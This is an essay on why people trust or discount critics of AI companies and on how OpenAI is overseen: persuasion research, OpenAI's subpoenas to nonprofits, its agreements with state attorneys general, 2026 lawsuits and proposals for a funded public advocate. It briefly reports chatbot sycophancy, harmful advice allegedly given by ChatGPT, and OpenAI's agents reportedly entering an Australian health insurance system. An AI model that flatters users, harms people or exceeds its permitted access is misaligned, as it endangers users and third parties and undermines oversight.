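Listeners judge a speaker's motives, but few calculate how far to discount a warning. Psychologists have studied these judgments, usually by showing different groups the same message or good deed and changing only what the speaker gains from it. These experiments did not involve AI, but they help explain why people believe some critics of AI companies and dismiss others.

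### A criminal who wants stricter courts

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview in which either a career criminal or a respected official argued for stricter or more lenient courts. The criminal failed to persuade students when he argued for leniency, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to illustrate that people trust speakers who argue against their own interests.

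Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken investigated the reasoning behind this effect in 1978. Wood (1978) describes their experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the quick change. Some participants learned that he had worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. In some versions he spoke to company workers, and in others to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

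Participants who knew the speaker had an environmental background thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. Those who knew he was speaking to environmentalists thought he might be telling the audience what it wanted to hear, a reporting bias, and considered him insincere. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. When he defended the river despite an industrial background, or in front of the company's workers, participants were more inclined to conclude that the facts had convinced him.

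Critics of AI companies can be suspected of insincerity or of bias, and proving their sincerity answers only the first suspicion. People may believe that a campaigner who has opposed AI for ten years means what she says, but still doubt that she has looked at the evidence fairly.

Wood lists nine earlier studies with broadly similar results, but she also mentions some that did not find the expected pattern. In one from 1968, a speaker who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but changed opinions as much as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also suspects that listeners who strongly disagree with a message will call it biased no matter who delivers it. If so, even a warning about human extinction from someone who sacrificed a great deal to give it may do little to persuade a listener who finds the idea absurd.

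### The assumption that people act for gain

To recognise that people are acting against their interests, a listener must first decide what those interests are and how much they matter. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) found that people tend to overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In one study, participants said whether they would give blood with or without payment, and guessed how many others would. In another, they gave their own views on smoking restrictions and guessed what smokers and non-smokers thought. Being paid and being a smoker made less difference to people's answers than participants expected.

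Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated both studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain, following plans they had registered in advance. They measured the error with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Psychologists often call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. People overestimated the effect of payment by 0.59 in the American sample and 0.57 in the British one, and the effect of being a smoker by 0.75 and 0.84. The researchers found no sign that people who care more about others' needs make the error less often.

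Miller and Ratner think people learn a general theory that self-interest drives behaviour and apply it too readily to others. In later work, they found that people with no personal stake in a cause expected others to react badly if they acted on it. This may be a particular problem for nonprofits. When a group spends months on the legal structure of a company it neither owns nor competes with, observers who hold that theory are puzzled, and could explain the group's work by assuming that someone is secretly paying for it.

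Money influences some people, so it is reasonable to wonder about a critic's funding, but people who do so are likely to overestimate how much it reveals about the critic's motives.

### Good deeds that also pay

When people find a private motive behind a good deed, they can judge it more harshly than plain selfishness. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) told 162 participants about a man who tried to win a woman's affection by volunteering several hours a week at her workplace. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, another that she worked at a coffee shop, and a third read both versions. On a nine-point scale, the shelter group rated his morality at 4.75 and the coffee shop group at 5.62, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The third group rated him about equally moral in both versions and thought his work at the shelter did more good.

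Newman and Cain's explanation is that a selfish volunteer at a shelter looks bad because he makes readers think of an unselfish one, whereas a selfish helper at a coffee shop does not prompt that comparison. They tested this with 145 people, who read about a shop owner seeking good publicity. Participants rated him 5.70 when he gave millions to charity and 6.34 when he spent the same money on advertising, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When participants were also reminded that he could have spent the charitable gift on advertising, or the advertising money on charity, the order reversed, and they rated him 6.53 for the gift and 5.49 for the advertising.

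*The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated that study with 501 Americans and a preregistered plan. The penalty was larger than in the original, with the owner rated 5.28 for charity and 6.76 for advertising, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. The reminder reversed it again. Participants also rated the owner as more deceptive for donating (5.06) than for advertising (3.36). This suggests a second mechanism, in which people resent someone who seems to be collecting moral credit under false pretences.

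The penalty can hurt the cause. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine choosing a promoter for a fundraising drive. One promoter charged a flat $10,000, while the other took 5 percent and usually raised more. Participants who imagined running a charity would forgo an average of $173,470 before hiring the second promoter. Those who imagined running a corporation raising money from investors would forgo $59,090. When Alcala and colleagues repeated the study, participants' ratings showed the same distaste for the promoter who profited from charity.

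OpenAI probably faces this penalty more than an ordinary software company does. Bret Taylor's argument that a richer business makes a richer charity pairs private gain with public benefit, as Newman and Cain's experiments did. People may therefore dislike the arrangement even if the charity does gain from it. They might judge it more fairly if they compared it with a realistic alternative, such as an AI company that gives nothing away.

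### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy for a private interest is to declare it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. When the advisers who gained from high guesses had to reveal this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 a jar to about $24. Participants allowed for the bias, but not enough, and their guesses got worse.

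In his dissertation, Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect listeners to discount their advice, so they raise their figure to compensate. They may also feel that they have given fair warning and are no longer obliged to hold back, which he calls moral licensing. Listeners often think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, so they may trust an adviser who seems honest, even though self-interest can bias an honest person's judgment without their noticing.

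Even an explicit warning about a person's motives may do little to reduce that person's influence. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students learned that whoever suggested the figure was trying to push their answers in that direction. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no significant difference.

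In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein repeated the basic disclosure result and found an important exception. In their first experiment, 97 advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and each advised a partner who could see only nine of the dots. The partner earned $5 for a nearly correct estimate, while the adviser earned most if the partner's estimate was at least 100 too high. On average, advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict stayed secret and 92 too high when the adviser had to disclose it. Partners who were told of the conflict trusted their advisers less but still made worse estimates.

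In a second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between an incentive that rewarded honest advice and one that created a conflict of interest. With disclosure, the share who chose the conflict fell from 63 to 33 percent, and the share of partners who got the answer nearly right rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason. In a third experiment, with 248 advisers, 39 percent accepted the conflict when nobody would know, 23 percent when disclosure was optional and 16 percent when it was compulsory.

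Disclosure therefore worked mainly by making people avoid conflicts. This supports funding rules for nonprofits, which can turn down a gift. Disclosure is less promising for founders and executives, who would still own their companies after declaring it. Deck and Tracy add in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients and have reputations to protect. But someone who buys financial advice can later compare it with the returns, while a member of the public may never learn whether a warning about an AI model was right.

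### The same warning from three speakers

Suppose a nonprofit, a rival founder, and the chief executive of the company that built a model all warn that the model is dangerous. The experiments suggest that people will react quite differently to each of them, though the exact numbers probably won't carry over to this case.

The rival founder will probably do worst. Listeners expect him to attack a competitor, so his warning looks self-interested, and they are likely to overestimate how much self-interest explains it. He may make things worse by saying that he speaks for humanity. Newman and Cain's results suggest that people would think better of a founder who openly said he wanted to win customers than of one who tried to win them while claiming to save the world.

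An executive who calls her own product dangerous may at first be especially convincing because, like a criminal who wants stricter courts, she seems to be arguing against her own interests. But this depends on what listeners think she wants. If they hear that a new safety law would keep smaller companies out of the market, they may think she is serving her own interests after all. She may then look more deceptive than an executive who never mentioned safety. This helps explain why some readers saw Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development as a sacrifice and others saw it as a sales pitch. They disagreed about how much slowing down would hurt Anthropic.

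A nonprofit has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, so people may well believe it is sincere. They can still suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that its view of the facts is one-sided, especially if its main work is campaigning against AI. Because people expect self-interest everywhere, they may look for a donor whose interests explain the nonprofit's behaviour. If they find one with a stake in the dispute, the nonprofit's reputation could suffer more than the size of the gift justifies.

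These predictions come from studies in which people read short texts about strangers. Most Americans already have an opinion of Musk, and political loyalty could easily outweigh the effect of a speaker's motive. Researchers could test the predictions directly by giving three groups the same warning, attributed to a different speaker in each group, and asking how dangerous they think the model is.

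Opinion polls about trust in institutions can't replace that test. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Results published in April 2025 showed that 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government and 59 percent had little or none in the companies. But a person could distrust AI companies in general and, for that reason, believe an executive who admitted that a product was unsafe. The poll does give regulators and companies a reason to be modest about claiming public support.

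### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind groups opposed to its restructuring, and it used his lawsuit to subpoena them. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* names six of them: Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, also received one.

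Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and that it was normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Kwon also claimed that The Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued, and that this raised "transparency questions".

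Encode had filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, so it was fair to ask whether he had helped pay for it. Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for AI safety research. But a gift made ten years earlier is weak evidence of who was directing the institute in 2025, and Encode could have agreed with Musk's argument without taking his money.

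The groups denied the connection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes a statement in which Calvin wrote that Musk was not involved with Encode. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said that the group had never spoken with Musk or taken funding from him, and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked even once, Landymore reports. He pointed out that the group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". This is good evidence that The Midas Project is independent, because a group secretly working for Musk would have little reason to insult his company.

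Johnston's reply about dates was weaker. He said The Midas Project was 19 months old, so it was founded around March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the timing. But many groups formed in those years as public concern about AI grew fast, so the timing alone is almost no evidence of who funded this one.

The subpoenas covered much more than funding. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to, and every text message and document related in any way to the restructuring. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI asked for his private communications about SB 53, the California law on frontier developers. The bill was still before the legislature when OpenAI served the subpoena. Kwon replied that OpenAI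 had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards.

The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that dates from 1948, was unlikely to be a front for Musk. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told NBC News that the foundation criticised OpenAI because it works in philanthropy itself and OpenAI had accumulated its assets for a charitable purpose. OpenAI subpoenaed the foundation after it had led a petition to California's attorney general, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

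OpenAI did not need a judge's approval to send any of these demands. In American federal courts, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena to someone outside the lawsuit, but must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly. The recipient can object in writing, and the party must then ask a judge to order the recipient to hand over the documents or do without them. Calvin said that Encode objected and that OpenAI never replied. This procedure protects a recipient who can find a good lawyer quickly, but others may hand over documents that a judge would have let them keep.

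A comment on *OpenAI #15* suggested asking for an order that the court review any further subpoenas to nonprofits before OpenAI sent them. OpenAI would then have had to explain in advance why it needed a charity's conversations with legislators to answer a claim about Musk's donations.

Kwon's public case relied on timing and on shared opposition to the restructuring, neither of which shows that Musk paid for the criticism. Calvin said he had no documents to hand over that connected his group with Musk or Meta, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained sues nonprofits*, which cites the San Francisco Standard.

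Insurers nevertheless refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news about the subpoena, Johnston said. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation, though he said only that this was "maybe" what had happened. His account does not prove that OpenAI intended the result, but the refusals harmed the group either way.

OpenAI lost some goodwill too. Current and former employees publicly criticised its tactics. One of them, Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He had much more to lose than the nonprofits' usual allies, so his criticism was harder to attribute to self-interest.

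### Musk, Meta and a talent agency

OpenAI also suspected Meta, Facebook's owner and an AI competitor. On 7 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, an OpenAI lawyer wrote to WME, the Hollywood talent agency run by Ari Emanuel. Jones (2026) reports in *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama* that the lawyer accused Musk of coordinating attacks on OpenAI with Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The lawyer told WME to preserve its communications about OpenAI, explain its work for Musk and his lawyers, and say whether it was working with Meta or other competitors.

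WME had begun sending out press releases for Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, a job that a public relations firm used to do. Emanuel was a longtime associate of Musk and had been involved in his bid for OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to ask WME about Musk than to ask The Midas Project, and a large agency could afford to answer.

There is good evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg had common interests and some contact. Text messages disclosed at the trial show that they discussed buying OpenAI together, although Zuckerberg did not join the bid. In December 2024 Meta had openly asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's conversion, and told him that Musk was well placed to represent Californians' interests. But two competitors can support the same outcome, and even talk about it, without running a joint campaign. The evidence that they controlled other critics is weaker still.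 Meta's letter is a good example of advocacy by an interested party, and because Meta signed it, nobody needed a subpoena to discover the company's role.

### A narrower way to ask who is paying

OpenAI could have used a one-page request to ask each group whether Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them had given it money or helped direct its work on the restructuring. The company's demand for every conversation with a former employee could deter employees who feared for their careers or shares from talking to watchdogs, because OpenAI might obtain the messages. The watchdogs would then lose their best source of information, even if they successfully resisted the subpoena.

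Legal work also takes up a much larger share of a small group's money than of OpenAI's. Suppose a nonprofit with a $500,000 annual budget needs a lawyer to spend 200 hours reviewing its messages, at $400 an hour. The $80,000 bill would take 16 percent of its budget. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in that much in about a minute. A company can therefore deter criticism without winning any dispute about the documents, and other groups drop campaigns because they have seen what happened.

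A disclosure rule could let people answer the first question without imposing these burdens. Any group that filed a brief about a company, or petitioned an attorney general about it, would state whether the company's competitors or opponents in court had provided more than, say, 5 percent of the group's income in the previous two years, and whether any of them had helped write the document. Groups that supported the company would have to disclose its money in the same way. Large gifts from other nonprofits would count if the money came from one of these sources, so that a competitor couldn't avoid disclosure by giving through an intermediary.

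The group would sign the statement under penalty of perjury. A company that wanted more information would have to give a judge specific reasons to think the statement was false. The judge could then order the group to disclose the relevant financial records, but not its conversations with employees, reporters or legislators unless they were directly relevant to the funding. If the statement turned out to be true, the company would pay the group's legal costs.

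A disclosure rule that covered only funders with a stake in a particular dispute would be easier to defend in court than a broad one, although donors might still challenge it. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The Court thought the state had demanded far more than it needed and that the requirement might frighten donors away.

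The experiments support announcing a disclosure rule in advance. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers often turned down a conflict of interest when they knew they would have to disclose it, and a nonprofit could refuse a gift from Musk before joining a case about his competitor. The disclosure should give the donor's share of the group's income, because people are likely to react more proportionately to "Musk provided 6 percent" than to "funded by Musk".

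Judges and reporters could also make better use of the group's disclosures. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A reporter who quotes a critic with a stake in OpenAI's restructuring could put the same question to a charity lawyer with no client in the dispute and print the two answers together.

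## Attorneys general and publicly funded advocates

Most critics of OpenAI's restructuring could only ask someone else to act, and many asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both officials could challenge the restructuring in court because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

### The case for an elected official

The law gives attorneys general the job of representing the public, whereas Musk and the campaign groups appointed themselves. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

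Attorneys general can also demand a company's documents before deciding whether to sue, whereas Musk got Greg Brockman's notes only after suing. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so one who bargains badly for the public can lose the job, while the public has no such power over Sam Altman or the head of a campaign group.

These advantages are more useful if the official has the staff to read the documents, wants to use the powers, and cares about people outside the state. The October 2025 agreements provide some evidence on all three.

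### What OpenAI agreed to

On 9 October 2024, Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. On 28 October 2025 she announced that she would not object to a revised version, subject to conditions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, set out his terms in a memorandum of understanding dated a day earlier, which the California Attorney General's Office (2025) published in full.

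| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The same, as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The same |
| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt it | The same, with a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval |
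| Observation | The committee's chair may attend all the company's board meetings | The same |
| Separate directors | Two within a year, including the committee's chair | The same number |
| Notice to the attorney general | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | At least 21 days' written notice of four kinds of change |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | None listed | Quarterly with senior company staff, and twice a year with nonprofit directors |

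Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance shareholders' returns against other interests, but OpenAI's directors must ignore those returns on questions of safety and security. They still have to recognise that a decision concerns safety, and a rushed product launch can easily look like a purely commercial matter.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has the right to observe board meetings. He receives the information given to the company's directors, but he is not a director and has no vote. The attorneys general do not attend the meetings, so they depend on what OpenAI tells them.

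California's notice clause covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, and a move of either headquarters out of the state. The clause gives Bonta time to object or go to court, but no veto. He can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense.

OpenAI does not have to give notice under this clause before it releases a dangerous model or signs a contract with a company in which its leaders hold shares. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year after the agreement, cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the agreement, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned Cerebras equity. The agreement requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies but leaves OpenAI to apply them.

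### What the critics did not get

Before the deal, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. It argued that OpenAI had in practice operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

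The critics kept the nonprofit in formal control, but they did not get an independent charity with its own assets or a nonprofit board made up mainly of people with no role in the company. The officials also let OpenAI abolish the cap on investors' profits, as *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported on the day of the announcement. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

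The officials had reason to compromise, because a lawsuit could have taken years and they might have lost. But they negotiated in private, and the agreement did not need a judge's approval. Critics could send letters but could not see OpenAI's financial evidence or question its advisers. Bonta relied on information from the company, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, though he reserved the right to act if material facts were missing.

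### A year under the agreement

OpenAI filled the second separate seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but notes that nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. Two of those nine joined in July 2026, so OpenAI had chances to separate the boards further and did not take them.

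The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It wanted him to examine whether the nonprofit's structure still provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project, which belongs to the same network as one of the coalition's members.

OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations", and its senior staff were to meet with his office at least quarterly. Yet when he sued the company in November 2026, he said that nobody knew the true extent of its violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he is right, he did not learn what he needed to know from those meetings. The meetings are private, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI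 withheld information or his staff failed to ask for it.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits in 2026

The states have relied mostly on laws that apply to any business. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, health data, minors and older users, the company's methods of keeping people engaged, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). OpenAI said it would cooperate. By August, none of the 42 had filed a complaint as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. By November, however, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users.

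Florida had sued first, on 1 June. Its complaint accuses OpenAI, and Altman personally, of negligence, selling a defective product, misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is also running a criminal investigation into advice ChatGPT allegedly gave to a man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

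Tom's Hardware reports that the civil case relies partly on Brockman's notes and other evidence from the Musk trial. Musk's suit failed, but a public official could still use the evidence it uncovered.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one of the claims depended on a federal law about children's data. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that he also wanted to keep minors off ChatGPT and end the chatbot's humanlike traits.

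The potential penalties are larger than under the new AI laws. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for a wilful violation, so the same number of violations would cost OpenAI $750 million, roughly one week of its revenue.

California's suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to news reports, the case rests on public nuisance and unfair business practices, not on the October 2025 agreement. Bonta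 wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Bonta had joined other attorneys general in warning Congress about incidents at several companies (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A prosecutor has to start with one case, and the Hugging Face attack was an obvious choice. But OpenAI's complaint will look stronger if comparable incidents at other companies lead to no action.

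### Staff, ambition, local industry and distant voters

The case for public officials depends first on whether they can do the work. An attorney general's office also deals with consumer fraud, pollution, health care and much else, while OpenAI can assign a team of lawyers to a single subpoena. Delaware's review took more than a year even with outside help. Joint investigations spread the cost among states, and California can charge the nonprofit for experts, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice. It could not use that arrangement to pay an engineer to examine OpenAI's safety tests.

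Political ambition can make officials more active, much as rewards encourage people to report fraud, but it can also lead them to choose cases that attract attention. In one week of October 2026, Uthmeier asked a judge to restrict children's access to Meta's platforms, won a ruling on a social media ban for minors and sued the messaging company Discord, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. AI was also a prominent issue in that year's governor's race.

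Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed Uthmeier, so Florida voters had not elected him attorney general when he sued OpenAI. Ambition is a less plausible explanation for the 42-state subpoena, because so many offices had to include both parties. Bonta filed his suit 13 days after the November election, too late to win votes in it, though he had announced the investigation before the election.

Dependence on local industry is a greater concern in California. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state's companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI mentions the company's jobs and tax payments, and his *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment to stay in California among the concessions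 he won. That commitment benefits Californians but not the rest of humanity, and it may have given OpenAI something to bargain with.

Delaware's politicians were pleased to keep OpenAI's legal home in their state, which earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Senator Chris Coons' office (2025) said the deal reinforced Delaware's position "at the forefront of corporate governance". This does not show that either attorney general was lenient with OpenAI, and Bonta sued it about a year later. But a state that needs this revenue may still hesitate to seek a remedy that would drive a company away.

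The premise about voters is weakest when the decision affects the whole world. Delaware has about a million people. In OpenAI's case, its attorney general also represents roughly 8,000 people elsewhere for every resident, and they cannot vote in Delaware's elections. Coons praised the agreement for leaving a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control, although the nonprofit's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity. Australians whose health insurance system OpenAI's agents entered cannot vote for Bonta or Jennings. Even local voters have to judge an attorney general on crime, prices and dozens of other subjects in the same election.

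An attorney general is therefore much better suited to enforcing existing law than to representing the world's opinion on AI. Enforcing existing law is enough for many purposes. A ban on deceiving customers or misusing charitable assets can also protect foreigners, and an attorney general can enforce it without knowing what humanity wants.

### An office paid to argue for customers

In the October 2025 negotiations, the attorneys general investigated the deal, bargained over it and decided whether to accept it. No other participant had the job of arguing that the attorneys general were asking for too little. American states have long divided this work differently when they regulate electricity, gas and water.

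A regulated electricity company must ask a state commission for permission to raise its prices. The commission allows it to recover its costs and earn a return on its investors' money. The company knows far more about those costs than its customers do. Suppose it has $4 billion of shareholders' capital and a million customers, and asks for a return half a percentage point higher than it needs. The excess would cost customers $20 million a year, or $20 each, which is too little for any one of them to hire an accountant to challenge the request.

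Many states therefore pay a utility consumer advocate to oppose the company. These offices became common in the 1970s and 1980s, when energy prices were rising. Some are independent agencies and others belong to the attorney general's office. Their lawyers, economists and engineers examine the company's evidence, call their own experts, question witnesses and can often appeal. The commission still makes the decision, so the advocate can openly argue for one side.

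California's version is the Public Advocates Office, which works within the state's Public Utilities Commission but has its own director, whom the governor appoints. State law requires it to seek the lowest possible rates consistent with reliable and safe service, a far clearer goal than benefiting humanity. It can also demand information from the companies the commission regulates.

California also compensates private groups, known as intervenors, that take part in these cases. A group must show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The commission can then order the utility to pay reasonable fees for the group's lawyers and experts, which the utility generally recovers through its prices. A group can qualify even if it loses the main argument, as long as the commission adopts some of its factual points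 or recommendations.

The courts had given television audiences a right to be heard in licensing cases. California's scheme also helps people afford to use such a right, but groups must pay their experts first and wait to be reimbursed. A group that spends $200,000 and has an 80 percent chance of recovering all of it, but otherwise recovers nothing, loses $40,000 on average. Groups are therefore safer making arguments the commission is likely to accept, especially since the commission also decides how much to pay them.

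### Did the advocates change anything?

In *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (2002), Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared electricity price reviews in states with and without a consumer advocate, and studied when companies asked for a review. Where an advocate existed, commissions tended to allow investors lower returns, and companies asked for reviews less often. A company that expects strong opposition may not make a weak request at all, an effect that a study of completed cases alone would miss.

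They returned to the question with Adam Fremeth in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014). They tracked price decisions in many states over a long period and controlled for other differences that might affect the outcome. They again found that advocates were associated with lower allowed returns and with prices that favoured households over other customers.

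These are correlations among states that chose whether to have an advocate. Voters angry about their bills might push a state both to create the office and to appoint tougher regulators. The office would then get credit for some of the regulators' work. Following states over time reduces this problem but can't remove it.

A lower return also isn't always good for the public, because a company that earns too little may neglect its power lines. When households pay less because factories pay more, the advocate has moved a cost from one group to another. The studies are good evidence that a funded opponent can influence a regulator. They are weaker evidence that the public as a whole is better off, and there is no comparable evidence for AI.

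### A third seat at the table

In *Tripartism* (1991), the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite went further, proposing that a public-interest group join the regulator and the company as a full third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the relevant law.

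They reason that inspectors and companies often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every breach, because the company fixes problems sooner and both sides save on legal costs. But cooperation requires repeated meetings, discretion and trust, which also make it easier for a company to capture its regulator. A third party that can see the evidence and go to court could preserve the benefits of cooperation while making a corrupt bargain harder to hide.

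Suppose a company could save $10 million by evading a safety rule, but would have to spend $4 million on favours and promises of future jobs to win over the regulator. It would gain $6 million by capturing the regulator. If it also had to spend $8 million to win over an independent group, it would lose $2 million and do better to obey the rule.

The example works only if the group is hard to capture. A small nonprofit might change its position for a $200,000 grant, or because it has come to enjoy its access to powerful people. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that someone must guard the group too, and proposed letting rival groups compete for its seat. Rivals could expose a group that had grown too close to the company, so the company would have to win them over as well.

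Competition could also reward the loudest group. A guardian afraid of losing its seat might oppose a sensible compromise to prove its independence. If the regulator chooses among the rivals, it can pick an undemanding partner, and if the groups' members vote, people who belong to none of them have no say. An office with a director appointed for a fixed term would be steadier, but easier to fill with someone's political ally. California's combination of a public office and paid private intervenors avoids relying completely on either.

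The sums in the example would be far larger for frontier developers. Avoiding a six-month delay could be worth billions of dollars to OpenAI, so it could afford to court several guardians at once, even without the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

### What an advocate for AI would need

Electricity regulators hold hearings at which an advocate can speak. American states hold none before a developer trains or releases a frontier model, so legislators would have to decide where an AI advocate could speak. California could begin with the changes that OpenAI must already report to Bonta. His office would send each notice to the advocate, who might have 14 days of the 21-day notice period to respond in writing. Bonta would publish his reasons before accepting a change that the advocate opposed. The advocate should also be able to ask a judge to review a decision that ignored important evidence.

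The office would need to see confidential evidence, including safety test results, incident reports and the minutes of OpenAI's safety committee. Staff could read the most sensitive material in a secure room and publish a summary that left out trade secrets and anything useful to an attacker. They would also need to question the engineers who ran the tests, since a written report may omit failures.

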